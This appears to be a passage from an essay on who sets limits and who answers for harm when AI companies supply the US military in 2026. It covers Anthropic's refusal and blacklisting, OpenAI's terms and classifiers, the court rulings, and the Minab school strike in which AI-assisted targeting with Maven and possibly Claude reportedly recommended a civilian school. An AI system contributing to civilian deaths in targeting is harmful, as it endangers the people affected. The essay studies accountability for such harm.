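The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. The Pentagon punished a supplier it relied on and has since largely replaced it. It needs to keep the power to do so. A writer in Lawfare suggests, for example, that a future president might want to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. It might be less willing to punish an obedient supplier whose model had helped to kill the wrong people, because a public penalty would also draw attention to the officials who had relied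 on the model.

### A claim of necessity without a forum

Walzer's leader has to admit the wrong and accept a penalty, so someone else has to hear the admission, test the claim of necessity and set the penalty. An executive who says that the country needed the surveillance model, when no forum can examine that claim, has offered a justification without the admission and penalty that the idea of dirty hands also requires.

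Blaming the other side further weakens a claim to dirty hands. An executive who says that the government decided is offering something closer to an excuse, and cannot also claim dirty hands for the same decision. The same is true of an official who blames the model. The detained teacher might hear two explanations, both partly true, without anyone admitting to having wronged her.

An executive who knowingly supplied a faulty model may be guilty even if there is no forum in which anyone can ask about it. But without one, other people have no reason to accept the executive's word that the wrong was necessary, and they cannot tell whether the executive faced a tragic choice or acted for profit.

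This argument does not require the public to see everything. A congressional committee meeting in secret could be an adequate forum if it could summon the executive as well as the general, read the whole contract and cut off funding. Some delay may also be acceptable, because accountability concerns past conduct. Investigators can restore redacted pages years later, provided that someone kept the records.

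### What a company can add

Supporters of partnership can fairly compare it with the alternative of a government laboratory building the same models. The laboratory's staff would work under official orders, and the agency would own the result. A company can refuse a contract, disclose what the government asked for and go to court. Anthropic did all of this in early 2026, and the public learned about a dispute that a government laboratory might have settled internally.

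Litigation can also bring out facts a company has not advertised. Anthropic said in its complaint against the Pentagon that some limits in its usage policy do not apply when Claude serves the military, as the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* points out. Anyone who had read only the public policy might have assumed that those limits applied.

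Employees and customers can act as informal forums for accountability. Fortune (2026) reported that Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly accused the company of "window dressing" over the safeguards in its Pentagon agreement. A scientist on a classified government project would usually risk much more by saying such a thing. A customer boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and OpenAI changed its terms. The company had faced questions, judgement and a consequence within a few days, which is faster than most legislatures act.

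A company may even be able to stop misuse as it happens. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud and keeps cleared staff involved. It says it can use classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of use, to check that nobody crosses its limits. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because a technical control can work immediately, while a contract dispute takes longer. It is unclear which would prevail if the control blocked something the contract allowed.

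At best, the company would be a forum for the agency, and could ask how officials had used its model, judge the answer and withdraw. Bovens does not require a forum to be the actor's superior, and courts are usually not superior to the actors they judge. But the Pentagon has shown little willingness to let its suppliers play this role. Anthropic reportedly asked how the military had used its technology in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though the company denies discussing specific operations. Under the terms Altman says the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI, the company would not get to ask such questions.

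The larger difficulty is that a company can check the government without being accountable to the public. Citizens cannot require a company to refuse, and they cannot vote out its chief executive if it refuses for bad reasons. Another writer in Lawfare argues that nobody should expect private companies to guard against the misuse of military AI, and sees Anthropic's punishment for trying as a warning. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, wants democratic institutions strong enough that the public doesn't have to rely on either the company or the state. That is a better aim, but supporters of partnership can reply that a company's refusal is useful while those institutions are weak.

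Publishing contract terms and using outside evaluators would help make the company's check answerable to the public. With the full text of a contract, a court or a reporter could see who had agreed to what. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that independent assessments would serve the public better than the companies' own accounts of their risks. Thompson would go further and appoint overseers in advance to look for flaws in how an organisation works. If they missed a flaw they should have found, the public would know whom to blame, even when many people had caused the harm.

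Such overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because people who know an organisation well often depend on friends inside it. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to test a model and the Pentagon's clearance to see how soldiers use it would depend on both institutions. Overseers with good access may still not reach a judgement. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and read top-secret documents, yet it declined to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that naming individuals would have blown the commission apart.

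### Evidence that would favour each side

If companies act as a real check on agencies, their objections should change what agencies do as well as what the agreements say. Good evidence would be a use that a company blocked and that stayed blocked, or an agency that gave a supplier or an evaluator the records of a disputed operation. The evidence would be stronger still if a company disclosed a failure of its own model before a journalist found it. OpenAI's revised terms are weaker evidence, because outsiders can see that the wording changed but not whether the Pentagon's conduct did.

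If partnership mainly spreads the blame, the company and the agency will keep giving separate accounts of the same harm, and neither will release the documents that could settle it. Suppliers will also be penalized more often for refusing terms than for products that fail. The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" and the treatment of Anthropic both fit this pattern so far, but they are only two cases, and neither began with an injured person seeking an answer.

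Record-keeping would be a good early test of accountability. An agency could log which model and version contributed to each strike or arrest, who chose its settings and who accepted its output. A company that wanted to be answerable could make such a log a condition of supplying the model.

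## Who sets the limits on use: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon moved to shut it out of defence work. A day after the refusal, OpenAI reached an agreement that it said protected the same two limits and a third. Amodei defended the refusal as the choice that respected democracy, and OpenAI defended its agreement the same way. Because the dispute was over who had the final say on military use, it is a good case for examining whether partnership gives AI executives a share of the public's authority.

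### From a contract negotiation to a blacklist

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The fullest account of these talks is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on the negotiators' emails.

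On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In its new AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) committed to using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He told Emil Michael's office to set up a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

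Anthropic had different reasons for its two exclusions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

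Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

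At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The technology analyst Ben Thompson noted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that this could badly damage Anthropic, because it runs its models on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have Pentagon contracts. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had written the risk assessment behind it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

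OpenAI had announced its own agreement on the night of 27 February. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and told the government that it opposed the designation. On 2 March it published additional wording on domestic surveillance. Amodei had meanwhile called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff that reached the press. He apologised for the message's tone on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

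### What the two companies' terms allowed

Amodei's statements and the court record describe Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI has published the main clauses of its agreement.

| Issue | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement of 27 February | OpenAI's additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses in general | Allowed, with two exclusions | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law permits it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" listed laws | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data the government buys |
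| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons at present | The model may not independently direct a weapon where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exclusion | The model may not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No change |
| The Pentagon's intelligence agencies | May use Claude | May use the models, under listed laws | Need a new agreement |
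| Technical control | Anthropic cannot see or block what users do on government systems | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff | No change |

Anthropic and OpenAI differed most over uses that the law permits but the company opposes. Anthropic's exclusions applied whether or not a use was legal. OpenAI's original limits mostly referred to existing rules. Its models were not allowed to direct a weapon by themselves where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, but the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI answers that its agreement refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this best for autonomous weapons, where it cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Elsewhere it uses phrases such as "applicable law", which could equally mean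 the law in force when someone uses the model.

The terms added on 2 March are considerably stronger. They forbid deliberate tracking of Americans, even with personal data that the government has bought, which was Amodei's example of surveillance the law allows. They also leave out the word "mass", so on their face they protect a single person as well as a whole population. But they cover only intentional acts. In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei had also worried about a model "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An analyst who asks about a foreign suspect and also receives a file on the suspect's American neighbours might not have broken OpenAI's term.

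OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models under this agreement. The clauses OpenAI quoted do not contain that assurance. The Intercept wrote that the company's muddled explanations that week raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

The new wording is also awkward for the Pentagon. If buying the data is lawful, the Pentagon accepted a restriction on lawful use from OpenAI only days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. But the clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so officials could read it as forbidding only what the law already forbids. In that case the Pentagon gave up nothing, and the clause does little to protect Americans. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected from the start that OpenAI's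 safeguards were weaker, because Hegseth had been so unwilling to concede the same points to Anthropic. OpenAI says the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal anyway, but later officials may disagree.

OpenAI is better placed to enforce its limits. Lin found it undisputed that once Claude was running on government systems, Anthropic could not see users' requests, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic's limits were promises by the Pentagon that the company could not check. OpenAI's classifiers can at least detect a forbidden request, and its safeguards can block it.

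OpenAI's technical argument about weapons is less convincing. The company reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which a cloud-only agreement does not provide. But a drone with a steady data link could take its instructions from a distant server.

The government has since restricted this kind of control. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. If the rule extends to classifiers, OpenAI may need the government's approval to tighten the ones it uses as a check on the government.

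### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

On 26 March, Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under one of the statutes (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). She saw no support in that statute for the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to drop Claude and use another supplier.

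In its final ruling on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Government lawyers had argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, a matter of great public concern, and that officials had tied the punishment to the company's public statements. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the President.

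Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by damaging its reputation and its right to compete for federal work without warning or a chance to reply. A reply could have made a difference, because Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which it had no technical means of doing. The government later stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

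The designation also failed under the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin read the statute as covering covert acts, which excludes a company's open argument over a contract. Hegseth also failed to tell Congress, as required, which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Lin therefore found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use to strike down unreasoned agency decisions. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic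 blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

The case in Washington, No. 26-1049, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

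On 25 September the same court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 2018 law covers anyone who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that these words imply hostile intent. The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, close to "control", and held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

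Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out both opinions. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court and considers the ruling a troubling precedent for contractors.

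The courts differed partly because the statutes are worded differently. The older law refers to an "adversary" and uses the verb "subvert", while the 2018 law uses the looser verb "manipulate". But the Washington majority also found no violation of the Constitution, while Lin had found two in the same week's events. That disagreement is about how far judges should defer to officials who invoke national security.

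On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote about the petition on 20 November.

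### What the rulings imply about a public mandate

A company's ability to enforce free-speech rights against the government suggests that it is not part of the government, but does not prove it, because public employees have free-speech rights too. Courts usually weigh an employee's right to speak against the government's need to run its workplace, and in 1996 the Supreme Court extended this test to contractors. Lin held that the test did not apply to Anthropic, reasoning that the government had done much more than end a contract and had used its general power over private business to make an example of the company. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway.

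The Washington majority gave Anthropic much less protection but did not make it any more a part of the state. When a general insists on an unwelcome condition, the defence secretary can overrule or remove him. The Pentagon could do neither to Amodei, so it stopped buying from his company and told other contractors to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. It is hard to see how an executive could be using the state's authority to impose a limit that the state treats as a security risk.

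The majority's reasoning may also affect OpenAI. If a company's motive is irrelevant, a supplier whose classifiers can block a soldier's request seems at least as able to "deny" the use of a system as one that relies only on a contract. An important difference is that the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's safeguards. But Anthropic's two exclusions had been in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon's agreement to them had not protected the company.

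Both rulings treat Anthropic as a company outside the state, though one gives it more rights than the other. That could have been different if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to order Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. Amodei would then have supplied it on the government's authority, with no say in the decision.

### The case against limits set by executives

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Behind the rhetoric is a serious argument that Americans can vote out a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot vote out Amodei. Ben Thompson asks what standard should decide which uses are acceptable, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Altman's instruction to his staff not to weigh in on particular strikes reflects the same view.

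Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes the argument more concrete in a post that Ben Thompson quotes. If a contract bans autonomous weapons except for defence, somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. They might have to decide, for example, whether a system is defensive if it protects an aircraft carrier that has sailed close to a hostile coast. Whoever interprets the contract would be making military policy, and Luckey does not want that person to be a corporate executive.

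Michael's account of one meeting supports this worry. He said in a sworn declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that no private company should take part in operational decisions, because whoever answered the call would be judging a particular operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its two exclusions, but granting exceptions by phone would have given it one, even if such calls were rare.

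Reliability matters to a military planner even if nobody ever makes that call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes on critical work but keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they can do. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief for the government in the Washington case.

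Ben Thompson adds an argument about power that does not depend on democracy. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replies that if AI is that powerful, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it independently. The company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader. Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, but he thinks its position ignores this reality.

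This may be correct as a prediction, but it is a poor justification. A government's ability to crush a rival does not show that it has the right to do so, and the same reasoning would support a dictator's seizure of an AI company. The democratic argument is better, but it supports Congress more clearly than it supports Hegseth, who set the "any lawful use" policy in a memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Voters have some control over him through the President who appointed him, which is more than they have over Amodei, but they have not decided that the Pentagon should use AI for everything the law does not prohibit.

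### The case for a right to refuse

Amodei concedes much of his critics' argument. He accepts that the military makes military decisions, that the Pentagon may choose a contractor "most aligned with their vision", and that Anthropic should help it change suppliers without disrupting operations. He claims only the right to refuse to supply a product for two purposes. If other suppliers are available, this refusal does not give Anthropic control over military decisions, just as a printer who declines to print a government's posters does not control the government's message.

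Amodei has the right to refuse even if he is wrong, but his reasons affect how much weight others should give the refusal. His case is strongest on autonomous weapons, because a company that has trained and tested a model knows a good deal about how it fails. Officials should want to hear the company's judgement before they rely on the model, and they could check it with their own tests. His objection to mass surveillance is political, and despite his technical knowledge he has no more authority on it than any other citizen who believes the law is out of date.

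He may well be right that it is. Surveillance law developed when it took many people to follow one person's movements through scattered records, and the cost protected most Americans where the law did not. Even Ben Thompson admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI's surveillance capabilities and agrees that often only the difficulty of the work protected people. Thompson and Amodei both want new laws and stronger oversight, but they disagree about what a company may do until Congress acts.

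Refusal seems the safer interim rule when the government has alternatives, because the Pentagon can buy another model if Amodei is wrong, as Hegseth told him it could, while people may lose privacy that no later statute can restore if the Pentagon is wrong. Refusal is harder to justify when there is no substitute. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had come to rely on one model, so a sudden withdrawal in February could have endangered people who had no part in the dispute. Amodei's offer to keep supplying Claude during a transition was therefore a necessary part of his case. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models, and it could no longer plausibly call a refusal by Anthropic a veto.

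This defence weakens the claim that executives act for the public. For Dorfman and Harel, the right to refuse the government's terms is part of what separates a contractor from an official. The more firmly Amodei relies on the freedom to decline, the less he can claim that the public authorised his decision, though he does not appear to claim this.

### The dilemma of mandate and choice

An executive who wants to claim dirty hands on the public's behalf seems to need both a mandate and a real role in the decisions, and it is hard to have both. An executive who carries out every lawful order may share the officials' mandate but makes few of the decisions, while one who keeps a veto makes real decisions without a mandate to make them.

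In the earlier example, an executive's model reads several million people's messages to find a planned attack. Under an "any lawful use" term, officials decide to search the messages, and the executive learns of it later or not at all. If the search is a justified wrong, the officials have dirty hands. The executive helped and may owe the detained people something, but did not choose to wrong them for the country's sake.

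Now suppose the company has kept the right to approve each large surveillance programme. The executive studies a plan, thinks of the people who will be wrongly detained, and approves it. Because the executive could have vetoed the plan, approving it is as much their own decision as refusing it would have been. This is much closer to the decision that Walzer's politician faced. But nobody elected or appointed the executive to make it, and the people in the database could reasonably ask why a company's approval counted for anything.

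One objection is that people who follow orders still have choices. A civil servant can resign, and an executive can decline to sign the contract. That is true, so no executive can escape responsibility by pointing to the word "lawful". But the difficulty remains, because the mandate and the choice concern different decisions. Officials authorised the search, while the executive decided on the company's behalf to do business with them.

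A better objection is that ministers have both a mandate and discretion, and a defence secretary does not lose authority by using judgement. But the secretary gets both the authority and the discretion from one appointment, and the president can take both away. Anthropic's discretion came from owning the model. So the dilemma holds for discretion that a company keeps for itself, but it might not for discretion that the government deliberately gives it.

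In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify, on its behalf, that designs meet safety rules. These employees use their own judgement, but the agency can overrule them or withdraw their authority. A well-known weakness of the arrangement is that the manufacturer still pays their salaries. In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Congress tightened the agency's supervision of these employees.

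An AI contract could do something similar. Suppose that, in the example of the 500 possible targets, the ministry appoints the company's chief executive to suspend the model if its error rate rises above the expected 2 per cent, unless suspension would leave a town undefended. The executive must report each decision within an hour, the minister can reverse it, and a legislative committee reads the reports. One night the enemy starts using decoys, and the error rate rises to 3 per cent, at which the model would wrongly confirm 15 civilian buildings as targets instead of 10. A town is under attack, so the executive leaves the model running. The defenders hold the town, and a family dies in one of the wrongly confirmed buildings.

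This executive made a choice under a borrowed mandate that meets the conditions of scope, source and revocability. The decision fell within limits set by officials, who could have reversed it, and there is a body to which the executive must explain it. If leaving the model on was right but still wronged the family, the executive has dirty hands in much the same way a minister would.

However, the authority in this case covers only one decision about one model, and a ministry would probably do better to appoint an engineer whose pay does not depend on the contract. The case also differs from what either company had in 2026. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic would have granted exceptions to its own rules, so the company would have been giving the state permission. OpenAI controls its safeguards with the Pentagon's agreement, but the published terms set no public standard for using that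 control and name no public body to review it. The June memo adds some government control by requiring prior approval, but that requirement by itself only limits what a supplier may do and gives the supplier no public task.

### What would settle who sets the limits

The full appeals court could settle part of the legal question. If it agrees with Henderson, a supplier will be able to insist openly on limits without counting as a security risk under the 2018 law, and the Pentagon will have to respond by buying elsewhere. If it agrees with the majority, suppliers will still have the right to refuse, but a company that uses it may lose its place in the whole defence supply chain. Either ruling would change how freely executives can act, but neither would give them a public mandate.

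Public opinion matters too, although a poll cannot give anyone the authority to set limits. The results would depend heavily on the wording, since the same person might agree both that unelected executives should not overrule the military and that a company should be free to refuse to help spy on Americans. A useful survey would ask who should set the limits on particular uses, such as searching purchased location data, and would include Congress and the courts as possible answers alongside the Pentagon and the companies.

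Congress could do the most. It could decide whether agencies may use AI to analyze data they have bought about Americans, and what tests a weapon must pass before it selects targets by itself. A company that then refused a permitted use would be acting on its own conscience, and could no longer say that Congress had not considered the question. Congress could also decide who may suspend a military model when it fails, and who that person must report to. If it named an executive, that executive would have a mandate from Congress for the decision and would no longer need one from Anthropic's or OpenAI's contract.

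## Who answers when a partnership does harm

On 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline ran out, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The American and Israeli war on Iran had begun that day, and the US military was using Palantir's Maven system to help choose its targets. Accountability in Bovens's sense would mean someone has to answer for the strike before a forum. American courts and Congress have handled several older cases in which a contractor played a part in harm caused by military or intelligence operations, and these give some idea of what the families in Minab can expect.

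### What is known about the Minab strike

Airwars (2026) has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to an Amnesty International satellite analysis described by Air Force Times, a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

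The United States has come close to admitting that it fired the missiles. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump blamed Iran in March but more recently told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

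Maven's general role in the war is also well supported. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The only account of how Maven handled this school's record comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation Torpey summarises. They said that US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The command's civilian-harm team had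 shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the launch.

CNN's sources blamed senior officers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had reported a similar view.

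Both accounts could be true, since the alerts may have been in a different system from the recommendations, or different people may have seen them. The software did not order the attack in either account, but the two have different implications for Palantir. If users trusted Maven to catch errors it was never built to catch, that raises questions about its design and about how Palantir and the military trained people to use it. If officers clicked past clear warnings, the fault is nearly all theirs.

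Claude's role is even less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has published evidence that Claude processed the school's record.

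### What the companies and the Pentagon have said

Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the data. It also told Bloomberg that finding flaws in the intelligence was not its job and that nothing showed its software had failed, Torpey reports. Two people who knew the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But after the strike, Palantir added features that check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and they have reportedly found some anomalies already.

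The new features suggest that such a check was feasible before the war, though they do not prove that the old software was defective. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as evidence of negligence, because companies would otherwise be afraid to fix things. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent it, "so they don't get them" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). On that view, the Pentagon should have asked for the check, but Palantir knew its product best and could have offered it.

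According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is believable, because Anthropic cannot see what users ask Claude on government systems. He agreed to sell the model on those terms, so he could not tell a grieving parent whether it had contributed, even if he wanted to.

The Pentagon has said much less. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, days after 46 Senate Democrats had sent a similar letter. The Pentagon has not answered the House letter publicly, citing its investigation. In July, lawmakers demanded that it release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By September, officials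 were telling Bloomberg that the investigators' report had been nearly complete for months.

In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by the 26th when the findings would be released. Two days after his letter, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still secret on 26 November.

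A United Nations fact-finding mission is the only official body to have published a judgement. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission considered the failure to update the target records and confirm that the building was military to be reckless rather than negligent, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, and it has no power to compel one or to punish anyone.

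### When a supplier shares the government's protection

Whether the families could hold Palantir liable in an American court depends a good deal on a case about a helicopter crash. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

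In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the law already protects the government from lawsuits over its officials' policy choices, and that deciding how much safety to give up for a better military aircraft is one of these choices. If the manufacturer had to pay damages for that choice, the government would end up paying through higher prices. So the supplier is protected because an official made the decision. Justice Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, which happen to have hatches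 that open outwards. The defence would not apply there, because nobody in government chose that feature.

A general-purpose AI model that an agency buys ready-made is much like the stock helicopter. The company selected the training data, decided how the model should behave and wrote the usage rules, and the agency ordered it by name. Suppose someone detained because of the message-reading model sues its maker, and the model flags jokes because of how the company trained it. The company would probably fail the first condition, because no official approved anything precise about jokes. Its defence might be stronger if the agency had learned of the flaw and kept buying the model, since some courts have held that this amounts to approval.

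An agreed error rate would give the company only limited help. Courts have usually wanted more than a general performance target, because the supplier still chooses how to meet it. In the example of the 500 sites, a ministry that specified a 2 per cent error rate would have approved the number of mistakes but none of the design choices that caused them. If the rate then rose to 3 per cent, the company would also fail the second condition.

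The third condition favours companies that are frank about their products. Amodei's warning that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons would count in Anthropic's favour if the Pentagon used Claude in one anyway. A company that knew of the same weakness and kept quiet would lose the defence. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so it gives a company little reason to look for them.

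The defence is also harder to use for companies that write their own rules for use. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, so if one of them failed and somebody died, it could hardly say that an official had made the choice. An "any lawful use" term would not protect a supplier either, because it covers only what the government may do with a model, not how the company should build it. The defence therefore draws much the same distinction as the dilemma of mandate and choice. A company shares the government's protection for decisions that officials really made, but is answerable for those it kept for itself.

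Even if a company loses the defence, the victim must still prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. If the defence succeeds, there may be nobody left to sue. Boyle's father could not have sued the government instead, because the Supreme Court does not allow claims against it over deaths in military service.

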